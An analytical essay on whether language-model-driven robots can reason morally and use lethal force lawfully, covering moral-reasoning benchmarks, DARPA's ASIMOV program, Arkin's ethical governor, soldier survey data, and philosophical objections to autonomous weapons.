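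To check that the scoring did not favor one conclusion, the researchers had experts write good arguments for opposite sides of 30 dilemmas. The two groups of arguments averaged 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1, with no significant difference. Good reasoning can therefore score well below the maximum. The researchers tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and others, and concluded that moral reasoning was lacking even in the leading models. Neither a model's size nor its results in mathematics, coding and science predicted its score.

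Researchers have since run the same test on newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue that the benchmark underrates all of them. Seth Lazar also co-wrote *Discerning What Matters* and *Beyond Verdicts*, which are much less optimistic. When Zhu and Lazar asked models to write criteria, as the philosophers had, the lists from three leading models covered 84 to 89 percent of the philosophers' points. The same models' ordinary answers had scored 68 to 72. Zhu and Lazar also used GPT-5.4 to find criteria that were too specific by the benchmark's own standard. After they replaced 44 percent of the criteria, the average score across 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

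The argument that some low scores came from badly written criteria is persuasive. The high scores are harder to interpret, because small models got them too. Gemma 3 4B, which can run on a laptop, scored 89.0 with the rewritten criteria, slightly ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro. Llama 3.1 8B covered 86 percent of the philosophers' points when it wrote its own list, but its ordinary answers scored 53.5. A long list of general considerations can match many criteria without showing that the model knows which consideration should decide the case. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that a model could do well on their task and still fail in messier settings. They did not repeat the experiment with irrelevant details, so their results don't show whether newer models have overcome that weakness.

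### From text to a robot

A robot that uses a language model to make decisions inherits the weaknesses the model shows in text. A model that misses what matters morally in a clear written description is unlikely to notice it through a dusty camera. Success on written cases is much less informative than failure, because a robot has to work out for itself what is happening in a scene.

The evidence on perception is discouraging, though it may already be dated. Zhu and Lazar cite EgoNormia, a 2025 benchmark that uses first-person video to test understanding of physical and social norms, on which the best vision-language models did far worse than people. They also cite a 2026 study in which irrelevant emotional context shifted models' moral judgments by more than 30 percent, even in fairly clear cases. A screaming bystander might have a similar effect on a robot. Snoswell and colleagues point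 out that even video tests usually cut the recording around the important moment, which reveals to the model that something important is happening. The checkpoint robot, by contrast, might watch an empty road for nine hours before anything important happens.

Time is another difference. The harder version of *MoReBench* multiplies a model's score by 1,000 and divides it by the average length of its answers in characters, so long deliberation lowers the score. But a robot's deadline is in seconds and depends on how fast the floor is giving way or the person is walking. Testers would have to measure whether the robot decides in time to make a difference.

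A chatbot can correct bad advice in its next message, but a robot cannot take back a shot it has fired. Before doing something irreversible, a robot should recognise what it doesn't know and try to find out, an ability that only three of the 69 papers tested. It must also act on what it understands. Snoswell and colleagues warn that a model's grasp of moral concepts does not predict whether its behaviour will conform to them.

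Testing for irreversible errors also takes far more trials. If a robot makes a fatal mistake at rate r, and trials are independent, the chance of seeing no mistake in n trials is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent and solving for r gives the highest plausible rate after n trials without a mistake, which is roughly 3/n when n is large. Twelve trials without a mistake are compatible with a rate of up to 22 percent. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 trials without a mistake, under conditions like those in which the robot will work.

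### DARPA's ASIMOV program

DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for advanced research, has funded a program to develop numerical benchmarks for how ethically difficult a military use of autonomy is and how ready a given weapon system is to handle it. The program, *ASIMOV* (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values), does not build autonomous systems or algorithms for them, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Wanted*. It is separate from Google DeepMind's benchmark of the same name.

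DARPA called for proposals in January 2024. In December it announced seven contracts, each for a different approach (DARPA, 2024). One went to a team led by Saab and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Another went to researchers at Arizona State University and the University of New South Wales, according to ASU News' *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness* (2025). The program has two phases and lasts 24 months, according to Keller's *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy*. If the work began around the time of the announcement, it should end around the end of 2026. No finished benchmark seems to be public, and it is unclear how far the contractors have got.

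Separating difficulty from readiness is a good idea, because a robot might be fit to guard an empty warehouse but not a village road. Keller compares the planned framework with Technology Readiness Levels, a widely used scale for the maturity of a technology. One problem with this comparison is that a single number for difficulty wouldn't show whether a scenario is difficult because the facts are uncertain, as at the checkpoint, or because norms conflict, as under the rubble.

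### A test for the checkpoint case

Testers could apply Haas and colleagues' proposal to the checkpoint by building pairs of scenes that differ in one feature. The starting scene is the original one, in which it is dusk and the person is carrying a long object and has not stopped after two orders to do so.

| Change to the scene | Should the robot's decision change? |
|---|---|
| The object is clearly a crutch, or clearly a rifle | Yes, because it is evidence about the threat, although carrying a rifle doesn't prove that someone is an attacker |
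| The person stops and raises both hands | Yes, because the person is complying and may be surrendering |
| The person does not react to a loud horn | Yes, towards using lights and gestures, because the person may be deaf |
| The soldiers have left the hut | Yes, towards backing away, because nobody there needs protection |
| Dust covers part of the camera | Yes, towards more caution, because the robot knows less |
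| The person has a different skin color or wears different everyday local clothes | No |
| It is Tuesday instead of Monday | No |
| The robot's instructions list the same options in another order | No |

The dust does not affect what the person deserves, but it should still matter because it makes a mistake more likely. Skin color needs an explicit rule because a learning system could find that it correlated with past attacks and treat it as evidence.

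For most scenes, the testers should specify a range of acceptable actions. Calling again, switching on the light and waking the soldiers could all be reasonable responses to the starting scene, but shooting an unidentified person would not be. Military lawyers should help set these ranges, and so should people who live along such roads, since they would be harmed by mistakes.

Written scenes would be a cheap way to eliminate bad systems early. Testers would then show the remaining systems long, uncut recordings in which most passers-by are harmless and nobody signals when a decision is due. Field trials with actors and a disabled weapon would follow. Simulation could supply the thousands of runs needed to detect rare errors, but only the field trials would include real dust, glare and hesitation. Testers should report wrongful shootings separately instead of averaging them with other results,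 because a good score for polite warnings can't make up for shooting a harmless person.

Testers should also compare the robot's stated reasons with its behavior. If it says it held fire because it saw a crutch, it should decide differently in some scenes where the object is clearly a rifle and an attack is under way. A robot that never fires would fail this test because it ignores a relevant difference. But it would never shoot the farmer, so an army could reasonably choose it over a robot that scored higher on competence.

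## Whether robots could use force more lawfully than soldiers

An army choosing a robot for the checkpoint would also want to know how often the soldiers it replaces shoot the wrong person. Ronald Arkin, who designed the ethical governor, bases his case for armed robots on this comparison. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, he concedes that robots will not behave perfectly in war and argues that they could still behave better than people. A US government commission on AI took a similar view in 2021, as Renic and Schwarz (2023) note in *Crimes of Dispassion*. The argument has four steps:

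1. Soldiers in combat break the laws of war, often out of fear, anger, revenge or exhaustion.
2. A robot would have none of these states and would not need to protect itself, so it could hold fire when it was unsure of a target.
3. A well-designed robot would therefore violate the laws of war less often than soldiers in the same circumstances.
4. If using the robot leads to fewer violations, using it is permissible and perhaps required.

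Arkin says he is convinced that robots can outperform soldiers in this way, but that it is too early to tell whether his own research will succeed. He concludes that the goal is "worth pursuing vigorously", which is a weaker claim than that armies must use such robots.

### What the Army's survey measured

Much of Arkin's evidence about soldiers comes from MHAT-IV, a survey that US Army medical experts carried out in Iraq between August 28 and October 3, 2006. It covered 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines, according to Karama's *U.S. Marines unlikely to report civilian abuse* (2007). Arkin and the Sun Journal give these results:

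| Answer | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that troops should treat noncombatants with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Would allow torture to save a comrade's life | 41% | 44% |
| Would allow torture to get important information from insurgents | 36% | 39% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |
| Had faced an ethical situation in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

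About 10 percent of each group admitted mistreating noncombatants by unnecessarily hitting or kicking them or damaging their property. Those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have done so. This result is the most useful to Arkin because a robot would not feel anger.

These figures are disturbing, but they cover only attitudes and conduct that troops were willing to admit. They don't show how many unlawful shootings took place or how often someone could have fired and held back, so they can't give a rate of unlawful killing. The team's mission was to assess mental health and the care available to troops, according to the catalogue record of the Office of the U.S. Army Surgeon General's *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) IV Operation Iraqi Freedom 05-07* (2006). The Los Angeles Times, in *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health*, described the ethics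 questions as the first in the series. Officials also chose the units with the most exposure to combat, HuffPost reported, so the answers may not represent the whole force.

In *Question autonomous systems is not why but how*, Arkin infers from the survey's findings on respect for noncombatants that civilian casualties "occur at staggering rates" as a result. The survey cannot support that inference. Renic and Schwarz cite a 2018 study by Larry Lewis, which found that close to half of the civilian casualties US forces inflicted in Afghanistan happened because people misidentified their targets. An honest and reasonable mistake is generally not a violation of the law of war, so a force could break the law rarely and still kill many civilians. If misidentification causes so much of the harm, the comparison between robots and soldiers depends less on a robot's lack of anger than on how well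 it identifies targets.

### Telling civilians from fighters

The British computer scientist Noel Sharkey doubts that machines can see well enough to use force lawfully. Renic and Schwarz report that in 2013 he and the anthropologist Lucy Suchman argued that autonomous weapons were not sophisticated enough to comply with the rules of distinction and proportionality.

Machines recognise objects far better now than in 2013, but their performance can fall sharply when conditions change. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on pictures of uncamouflaged military vehicles. On a measure that combines finding a vehicle with naming its type, the detector scored 86.6 out of 100 on new pictures of the same kind and 56.8 on pictures of camouflaged vehicles. Adding artificial camouflage to some of the training pictures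 raised the second score to 69.9, recovering less than half of the loss. The test used only 303 pictures of camouflaged vehicles. Most of the vehicles were still clearly visible, so the detector's main difficulty was telling similar types apart. Mistaking one tank for another doesn't endanger civilians, but the result shows how much a detector can depend on details that an enemy can hide with camouflage.

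In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) ran a general-purpose classifier on images of vehicles cropped from three videos from Ukraine. It was right 81 percent of the time on one video, 88 percent on another and 45 percent on the third. They had not trained it for this task, so a specialised system would probably do better. But an army that had tested it only on the first two videos would have greatly overestimated its accuracy on the third. Alblas and colleagues add that nobody can test such a model on every possible input.

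People are harder to classify than vehicles, because a person's legal status can depend on what they are doing. They can also try to deceive the machine. *VFACamou* (2026) presents clothing patterns that significantly reduce how often drone-mounted detectors find the wearer. If fighters wear such clothing and civilians don't, civilians will make up a larger share of the people detected by a weapon that relies on these detectors.

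Even an accurate classifier produces many false alarms when attackers are rare. Suppose 1,000 people approach the checkpoint over several months and one of them is an attacker. If the classifier wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless people, it will flag about ten of them, so at most one flagged person in eleven is an attacker. Arkin answers that a robot can take the time to look again before firing. In IEEE Spectrum's *Autonomous Robotic Weapons Could Reduce Civilian Casualties*, he says robots can "assume risk on behalf of the noncombatant". This is an advantage when only the robot is in danger. At the checkpoint, waiting also endangers the soldiers in the hut, and their commander may set the robot to fire sooner than Arkin would like.

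### Weighing civilian harm against military advantage

Whether someone is a civilian is a question of fact, but weighing civilian harm against military advantage is harder because the two have no common unit. Arkin's governor looks up acceptable damage in a table, so somebody has to make that comparison in advance.

The philosopher Erich Riesen sees no problem in this. In *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022), he argues that people can judge beforehand how much collateral damage is acceptable, and that whether a machine can reliably carry out their judgments is an empirical question. For instance, an international body might set a maximum percentage of noncombatants among those killed in a certain type of attack.

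A machine could apply such a limit, but a percentage leaves out the military advantage. Three civilian deaths might be acceptable if the attack stops a missile launch but plainly excessive if it destroys an empty truck. The army could add categories for the value of the target, but that value changes during a battle. A bridge may be vital while enemy tanks approach it and almost worthless an hour after they cross.

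Human commanders have no common scale for weighing civilian harm against military advantage either, and they often disagree. A robot should not have to meet a standard that no person meets. But when competent lawyers disagree about which attacks were excessive, nobody can count violations reliably, and this limits what a comparison between robots and soldiers can establish. For this reason, *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), which tests language models in simulated conflicts, measures two kinds of strike separately. It counts any strike on a purely civilian target as an apparent violation. It does not count strikes on dual-use infrastructure, which serves both civilians and the military, as illegal in themselves, because they call for a careful assessment of proportionality. Arkin's claim is therefore easiest to test on clear violations, such as shooting someone who has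 surrendered.

### Mercy, disobedience and repeated errors

Human feelings also prevent some killings. During the My Lai massacre of 1968, the American helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson landed between US troops and Vietnamese villagers and had some of the villagers flown out. Dawes (2022) argues in *Autonomous weapons as a solution to war crimes?* that direct contact inhibits violence because people notice whether someone looks young, frightened or wounded. Arkin cites a 1947 study in which only 15 percent of the soldiers interviewed had fired at enemy positions in an engagement, although 80 percent had the opportunity. Historians have since questioned the 15 percent figure. Arkin presents the low firing rate as a lack of "offensive spirit", but some of those soldiers may have been unwilling to kill.

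Nobody knows how often soldiers relent or refuse, since holding fire rarely leaves a record. Soldiers' answers in MHAT-IV about reporting comrades suggest that armies shouldn't rely on such restraint. Disobedience matters most when the order is criminal. A commander who wants to destroy a village needs soldiers willing to do it, but with robots he might only need access to their settings. Engineers could give robots the power to refuse, but in *Military robotics and the robotics community's responsibility*, Arkin lists the military's possible reluctance to grant them that right among the arguments against his position.

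Dawes, who wrote his paper for the campaign group Article 36, argues that atrocities generally come from systems and not from the personalities of those who commit them. Arkin's own list of explanations for war crimes partly supports this. The list includes revenge and frustration, which would not affect a robot. But it also includes unclear orders, the lack of a clearly defined enemy, and pressure to produce a high body count, all of which could influence the people who program and deploy the robot.

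Robots that share software can also share its mistakes. A frightened soldier makes one mistake at one checkpoint, but if 500 robots run software that mistakes crutches for rifles, all 500 can make that error until someone discovers it. The army could then correct every robot with one update, which it can't do with soldiers. Renic and Schwarz object that when a weapon improves through its errors, those errors often kill people. Each update also makes it harder to verify that the weapon still works as intended.

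### A person aided by a machine

Arkin compares robots with soldiers, but an army could also give its soldiers better machines and leave the decision to them. Many of the six advantages he claims for robots would survive this change:

| Advantage | Would a person who approves each shot have it? |
|---|---|
| No need for self-protection | Yes, if the person operates the weapon remotely |
| Better sensors | Yes |
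| Faster combination of information | Partly, because the person needs time to understand the result |
| Monitoring how comrades behave | Yes, and the monitoring machine need not carry a weapon |
| No fear or anger | Partly, because a remote operator is safer but can still be angry |
| No forcing of new information into an expected pattern | No |

Arkin illustrates the last advantage with the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. He cites the view that this happened partly because the crew distorted or ignored information that contradicted their expectations. The ship carried Aegis, an advanced combat system, so good equipment does not always prevent this error. A classifier can fail in a similar way if it has to assign an unfamiliar object to one of the categories it knows.

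The only benefits that depend on autonomy itself are therefore greater speed, the ability to work without a radio link, and the absence of human emotion at the moment of attack. Whether they outweigh the loss of a human check depends on how carefully people examine a machine's advice when they have only seconds.

In *The Moral Case for the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Riesen (2022) compares robots with people aided by technology but does not require the robots to do better. The philosopher Bradley Strawser defended drones on the principle that a state fighting a just war should not expose its soldiers to unnecessary lethal risk. Riesen extends this principle to the risks of psychological harm and moral guilt. If an autonomous weapon complied with the laws of war as well as the average drone with a human operator, he thinks the state would have a strong reason to use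 it, because fewer soldiers would have to make decisions about killing. He leaves open whether engineers can build such a weapon and says other objections might still outweigh this reason.

Riesen also argues that machines could use non-lethal methods that are too dangerous for soldiers. He mentions John Canning's proposal for a machine that targets weapons instead of people. At the checkpoint, a robot might drive up to the farmer and take away the shovel. This is a good reason to develop robots that can disarm people, but it does little to support letting them kill, and Riesen accepts that it applies equally to remotely controlled vehicles. His argument about guilt and psychological harm favors autonomy, but the benefit goes to the army's soldiers. If the weapon led to more civilian deaths, the people killed would have had no say in that trade-off.

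### How fewer errors per attack can mean more deaths

A lower error rate reduces civilian deaths only if the number of attacks doesn't rise too much. The expected number of civilians whom an army kills by mistake or unlawfully is:

number of attacks × share of attacks that wrongly kill civilians × deaths in each such attack

With invented numbers, robots could make less than half as many errors per attack as soldiers and still kill twice as many civilians:

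| | Soldiers | Robots |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 200 | 1,000 |
| Share that wrongly kill civilians | 5% | 2% |
| Deaths in each such attack | 2 | 2 |
| Total wrongful deaths | 20 | 40 |

The soldiers' error rate is 2.5 times the robots', so the robots do more harm if they carry out more than 2.5 times as many attacks, or more than 500 in this example. Lawful collateral damage lowers that limit. If each attack by soldiers or robots also lawfully kills an average of 0.1 civilians, the soldiers kill 40 civilians in total, and the robots exceed this after 286 attacks. If robots were no more accurate than people, as Riesen's standard allows, any increase in attacks would mean more deaths.

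Dawes expects attacks to increase, since autonomous weapons could strike more targets over wider areas and longer periods. Renic and Schwarz point to the American drone program, in which standards for choosing targets slipped as killing became routine. Barack Obama later said that the program's machinery "started becoming too easy". Because people approved those strikes, the example shows that convenience can lead to more killing, but not that autonomy would make it worse. Riesen says the objection that safer wars would be more frequent applies to any technology that protects soldiers, and that its strength depends on evidence. An army might also use robots in place of artillery, in which case the same number of attacks could kill fewer civilians. A fair comparison would therefore measure total civilian harm, with and without robots, for the same military result.

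### The case against dispassionate killing

Arkin assumes that removing emotion removes an important cause of atrocities. Renic and Schwarz agree that rage and fear lead soldiers to murder civilians, but argue that some of the worst killing in history was cold and systematic. In their view, violence that mainly aims to classify and eliminate targets efficiently harms both the people it targets and those who carry it out.

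People targeted by category lose the chance to show that they do not belong in it. In Vietnam, American commanders measured success by body count, and troops came to see anyone in a conical hat or loose black clothing as a possible enemy. Renic and Schwarz think an autonomous weapon would repeat this by reducing people to statistical patterns.

Autonomous weapons may weaken moral restraint in the people who use them to kill, through three processes identified by the psychologist Herbert Kelman. Authorization lets people leave moral judgment to an authority, routinization leaves them few occasions to ask whether they should act, and dehumanization makes the victims seem less than human. With autonomous weapons, the authority could be a computer whose calculations the operator doesn't understand. An operator who supervises hundreds of engagements may focus on the procedure and stop thinking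 about the deaths.

This is a serious objection to the idea that a machine is safe because it is calm, but it is less convincing as a claim about every autonomous weapon. The Israeli Harpy, which Riesen describes as searching a limited area for enemy radars, does not classify people. The laws of war are also systematic, as Renic and Schwarz acknowledge, and a fixed ban on shooting people who surrender protects them because it doesn't depend on a soldier's mood. The historical cases were campaigns run by people, so they can suggest what might happen with autonomous weapons but not how often.

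Arkin had also warned that distance allows a "numbed killing" in which people forget that their weapons produce dead human beings, and he concluded that engineers must build restraint into the technology itself. Renic and Schwarz conclude instead that more technology will deepen the problem. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, who defends autonomous weapons, says that they decide nothing and only execute targeting rules that people have programmed. Renic and Schwarz call such observations "true but incomplete" because developers also train these systems. They continued the dispute in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (Schwarz and Renic, 2025), written for a symposium on Heller's work.

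### The missing data

To settle the empirical part, researchers would need records of similar missions carried out by soldiers, by people aided by machines and by autonomous weapons. The records would have to include every attack, every attack considered but not carried out, and the civilians killed or injured. Independent lawyers would then have to judge which attacks were unlawful, ideally without knowing who or what carried them out. Researchers would also need to know whether an army carried out more attacks after it acquired autonomous weapons.

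No such records are public, and even the human side of the comparison is uncertain. Dawes writes that information on civilian casualties from drones is unreliable and that official reports probably understate them. For autonomous weapons, Human Rights Watch (2026) and other campaign groups said in November that reports of testing and deployment were growing, but such reports seldom include the number of attacks or errors. Stein and colleagues note that military image collections are often small, sensitive and hard to expand, which makes realistic testing difficult outside the armed forces. The armies and manufacturers that could supply better data have reasons to keep it secret, since it would show an enemy what their weapons fail to recognise.

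## Whether a machine can exercise moral judgement

Better records could show whether robots break the laws of war less often than soldiers, but they would not address the objections of philosophers who hold that a machine cannot judge morally at all, or that using a machine to kill is wrong even when it picks the right target. AI Impacts' *Machines and Moral Judgment* defines a moral judgment as a judgment about what is right or good. By that definition, Arkin's ethical governor makes no moral judgment when it lets a robot fire, because it only checks that the shot meets a list of constraints.

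In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) set out two objections to autonomous weapons that they hoped better technology could not remove. Most earlier objections depended on faults that engineers might fix, such as poor targeting, and many applied equally to driverless cars. They had in mind narrow systems, which might choose targets in ways that puzzled their creators but could not play chess or pass a Turing test.

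### The argument that morality cannot be codified

One of their objections has this form:

1. An autonomous weapon can exercise moral judgment only if moral judgment is codifiable, meaning that someone could reduce it to an exhaustive list of principles.
2. Moral judgment is not codifiable.
3. Therefore, autonomous weapons cannot exercise moral judgment.

A case against using autonomous weapons also needs a premise from just war theory, that those who fight must be able to recognise moral reasons and act on them. In *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015), the philosopher John Danaher notes that Purves and colleagues spend little time on what he numbers premise 1. They seem to have thought it obvious, because programmers give computers step-by-step instructions.

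For premise 2 they rely on philosophers such as John McDowell, who argued in 1979 that anyone who wrote down what virtue requires would eventually meet a case in which applying the rules mechanically seemed wrong. The rules of engagement for Kosovo illustrate the difficulty. They allowed force against someone "about to commit an act which endangers life" if there was no other way to prevent it. At the checkpoint, whether force is allowed depends on whether the person is "about to" do that, and on whether calling a third time counts as another way. An army could write further rules to define these phrases, but someone would have to interpret those too.

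Jonathan Dancy, a moral particularist, argues that no feature of a situation always counts the same way. An officer's order is normally a reason to act, but an order to shoot prisoners gives a soldier no reason to shoot them. If Dancy is right, a robot that gives obedience a fixed weight, as Kasenberg and Scheutz's robots would, will go wrong in some cases, however carefully its designers chose that weight.

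### Whether learned systems follow rules

Danaher replies that a machine can learn from a large set of sample cases instead of being given a list of principles. He also mentions copying the workings of a human brain in a computer, though that technique is still at an early stage.

A neural network follows rules of arithmetic, none of which states a moral principle. It multiplies and adds numbers in a fixed order, and someone with enough time could repeat the calculation by hand. The word "codifiable" is therefore ambiguous. If it means that people could write down moral principles and apply them mechanically, McDowell may well be right that morality is not codifiable, but premise 1 is false because a learned system doesn't need a list of principles. If it means that some finite calculation would produce the right verdicts, premise 1 is true because a computer can only reach verdicts by calculation.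 But premise 2 then means that no calculation, however long, could match good human judgment, and McDowell's point about codes of conduct doesn't establish this.

Purves and colleagues also cite Hubert Dreyfus, who held that discrete instructions could never reproduce the tacit knowledge behind human decisions. His claim is closer to the one they need, but it is harder to defend than it was in 2015 because language models now display a great deal of knowledge that nobody wrote into them as rules.

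According to particularism, one new detail can reverse the moral significance of a familiar feature. A neural network can let the importance of one feature depend on all the others, which a list of fixed weights cannot do. But the network has to extrapolate from its training cases, and these may mislead it when a new detail changes what matters. People also learn from a limited number of cases, so particularists have to explain how people manage. Some philosophers in McDowell's tradition answer that a good person has an overall conception of how to live, which no list captures, and uses it to recognise the details that matter. Researchers can partly test whether a network has anything that serves the same function, and language models have had mixed results so far.

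Purves and colleagues accept that their premises could be false, but say that if they are true, they hold "in every possible world where there are minds and morality". Danaher thinks this makes the argument a weak basis for a campaign, because the premises are deeply uncertain and claims about what AI can never do have often turned out wrong.

### Whether matching human verdicts would be enough

Perhaps a machine needs only to reach the verdicts a good judge would reach. Danaher separates three kinds of mistake a weapon could make: missing a relevant fact, applying the wrong moral judgment, and carrying out a sound decision badly, for instance by firing too late. He imagines a slow soldier with sound moral judgment who picks 200 morally inappropriate targets in 1,000 attacks, and a machine with no moral judgment that picks 50. It's hard to see why anyone should prefer the soldier.

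The example assumes that the machine's 5 percent will hold in new situations. McDowell's point gives a reason to doubt this, because a machine may fail in exactly the cases its designers and testers did not foresee. The warning is sensible, but the objection then depends on how well machines generalise, so better technology could remove it after all.

Susanne Burri avoids the question by leaving the moral judgement to a commander. In a passage quoted in *A case for “killer robots”*, she argues that autonomous weapons don't have to be sophisticated moral deliberators, because a conscientious commander can send them only where they are able to identify the conditions that make killing permissible. An autonomous submarine that hunts other submarines, for example, has to recognise its targets, but its commander can decide beforehand whether sinking them is justified. The submarine might still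 mistake a boat full of refugees for an enemy vessel. Burri's condition would rule out using a robot at a checkpoint that farmers pass every evening, unless it could reliably tell them from attackers.

### Acting for the right reasons

The other objection of Purves and colleagues applies even to a machine that always chooses correctly:

1. Those who kill in war ought to do so for the right reasons.
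2. Acting for a reason requires mental states such as beliefs and desires, which probably require consciousness.
3. Machines have no such states and will not have them in the foreseeable future.
4. So a machine that kills does not do so for the right reasons, even if it picks the right target.
5. There is therefore a serious moral objection to using it to kill.

Premise 1 has a long history in Christian thought about war, going back to Augustine's concern with the soldier's will. Purves and colleagues conclude only that there is a strong reason against deploying autonomous weapons, which other reasons could outweigh, for instance if the machines made far fewer mistakes than soldiers. Critics sometimes overstate this conclusion. *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, a short reply, presents the argument as showing that deploying such weapons is impermissible.

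To support premise 1, they imagine a racist soldier who kills members of a group he hates, but only those who are lawful targets. Most people would want the army to send someone else, even if the same enemies would die. They also imagine a sociopathic soldier, who hates nobody but does not treat another person's death as a reason to hold back, and they compare the machine to him. Some sociopaths will inevitably get into any army, but deploying these machines would be like adopting a policy of fighting wars with sociopaths.

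The racist soldier is a poor comparison because a machine feels no hatred. The fact that his bad reasons matter doesn't show that having no reasons would matter too. People are also uneasy about him partly because they expect him to shoot civilians once he thinks he can get away with it. The sociopath is closer to the machine, but he too seems dangerous in situations that his orders don't cover. If he were certain never to kill wrongly, the remaining unease might come from the thought that a human being ought to care about other people, which nobody expects of an artillery shell.

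Purves and colleagues would answer that a shell does not choose its victims. They accept the awkward consequence that a landmine able to tell soldiers from civilians would face an objection that doesn't apply to an ordinary landmine, because only the improved mine chooses whom to kill. They add that the improved mine would still be better in one important way, since it would spare civilians. But if the objection applies only to the mine that kills fewer innocent people, it can't be a strong reason to prefer the ordinary one. The requirement that a machine have reasons of its own also seems to concern killing rather than life-and-death decisions in general. If a robot could reach only one of two people trapped under rubble, few people would refuse to use it because it lacked such reasons.

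Purves and Jenkins, two of the three philosophers, have since conceded in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, written with Skerker, that the objection "cuts both ways", because a machine that cannot act for the right reasons cannot act for the wrong ones either. If most soldiers killed from evil motives, a concern about motives would favor machines. Garry Young, in *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022), argues that machines are preferable even to soldiers who are likely, but not guaranteed, to act for the right reasons, and that only ideal soldiers would be better in this respect.

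Young's conclusion depends on how bad it is to kill for no reason. Suppose that soldiers carry out nine in ten killings for the right reasons and one in ten out of hatred. If machines replaced them, all ten killings would be for no reason. Judged by motives alone, this would be an improvement only if killing out of hatred were more than ten times as bad as killing for no reason. If killing for no reason is not wrong in itself, any killing out of hatred by soldiers would favor using machines. There is no agreed way to compare how bad the two kinds of killing are.

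### Whose reasons matter

The reasons that matter may instead be those of the people who deploy the machine. Michael Robillard argues in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017) that Purves and colleagues describe the weapon incoherently, because they treat it as making genuine decisions for which it is not responsible. In *What the present debate about autonomous weapons is getting wrong* (2017), a shorter version for a general audience, he concludes that there are "no killer robots, just us". The charge of incoherence seems too strong, since a guard dog can choose whom to bite without being morally responsible. But we would not use the dog's reasons to judge whether its owner was right to release it.

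In *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?* (2022), the political philosopher Alex Leveringhaus separates two choices. A programmer decides that an autonomous weapon will attack enemy combatants, and the weapon then selects which combatant to attack. He compares this with an artillery operator who fires at enemy positions without knowing whom the shell will kill. In both cases, the person is killed for being a combatant.

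This answer works only if the weapon selects people by the feature that its users regard as a reason to kill. The commander at the checkpoint wants to stop armed attackers. If the robot shoots a man because he is aiming a rifle at the hut, he dies for the commander's reason. But suppose a learned classifier reacts to the man's limp, because people with limps happened to take part in earlier attacks. Even if he was an attacker, he dies because of a feature that nobody treated as a reason to kill him. The right-reasons objection is much more persuasive in this case, and it doesn't depend on whether the robot is conscious.

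### Feeling and its substitutes

The computer scientist Amanda Sharkey argues that robots lack the biological basis of morality. She draws on the philosopher Patricia Churchland, who traces morality in mammals to caring for kin, recognizing others' mental states, solving problems in groups and learning social practices. The brain chemistry of attachment makes a mammal anxious when its young are in danger. People extend this concern to others and adopt social standards, partly because approval is pleasant and rejection hurts. A robot has no living body, so it can't feel pain or care what happens to itself, let alone to anyone else. Sharkey asks how a robot without guilt or regret could reflect on the harm it had done and change its behavior.

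She concludes that people should keep robots out of roles that require moral understanding, including armed roles and minding children, where a robot would have to decide when to praise or restrain a child. She admits she cannot prove that robots will continue to lack such understanding.

Skerker and colleagues make the related claim that machines cannot understand the value of human life because they have no personal projects and no sense of their own mortality. Leveringhaus doubts that soldiers always meet this standard. NATO's bomber pilots flew over Kosovo at 15,000 feet and never saw their targets, and he finds it hard to imagine that the value of life was foremost in their minds.

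Malle and Scheutz would answer Sharkey as they answered LaChat, by saying that careful attention to other people's welfare can take the place of feeling. They would study the behavior that people take as a sign of caring, such as giving someone priority, paying attention to them and helping them, and build robots that do these things. They see no need to build a special internal "caring state". They also expect the robot to learn from blame. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* likewise argues that useful military robots, which will sometimes make mistakes, must be able to interpret and respond to blame. That ability would serve at least one function of guilt.

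Research on psychopaths does not settle whether moral judgement requires emotion. Psychopaths may be unable to appreciate moral reasons, or they may know right from wrong but not feel moved to act accordingly. If the second interpretation is correct, emotion mainly supplies motivation, which a robot may not need because its program turns a verdict directly into an action. Psychopaths also differ from other people in several emotions, including guilt and fear of punishment, so studying them doesn't show which emotion is essential.

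Sharkey's argument does not establish that robots can never judge morally, because a capacity that developed one way in mammals may be achievable in other ways. But Malle and Scheutz's reply depends on designers knowing everything that feeling does. A soldier's pity may draw his attention to a frightened face when his orders are to watch the person's hands. Designers could make a robot check faces too, but only after someone had realised that faces mattered. A list of the functions of feeling could therefore be incomplete, just as a list of moral rules could.

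### The choice not to shoot

Leveringhaus bases his own argument on the human ability to refuse to kill. Soldiers have often declined to attack an enemy even under orders. He says an autonomous weapon will kill once it has selected a person, so removing humans from the point of attack makes it impossible to revise the decision to kill.

Taken literally, this claim is too strong. Designers could program a weapon to call off an attack when a civilian comes close, and Briggs and Scheutz built a robot that refuses some orders. But no such robot can spare a person whom all its rules permit and require it to kill. Designers could make it hold fire at random in one case in twenty, but then its choice of whom to spare would have nothing to do with the people themselves. They could also program it to spare attackers who look very young. That would save some lives, but the mercy would come from the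 designers and would cover only the circumstances they had imagined.

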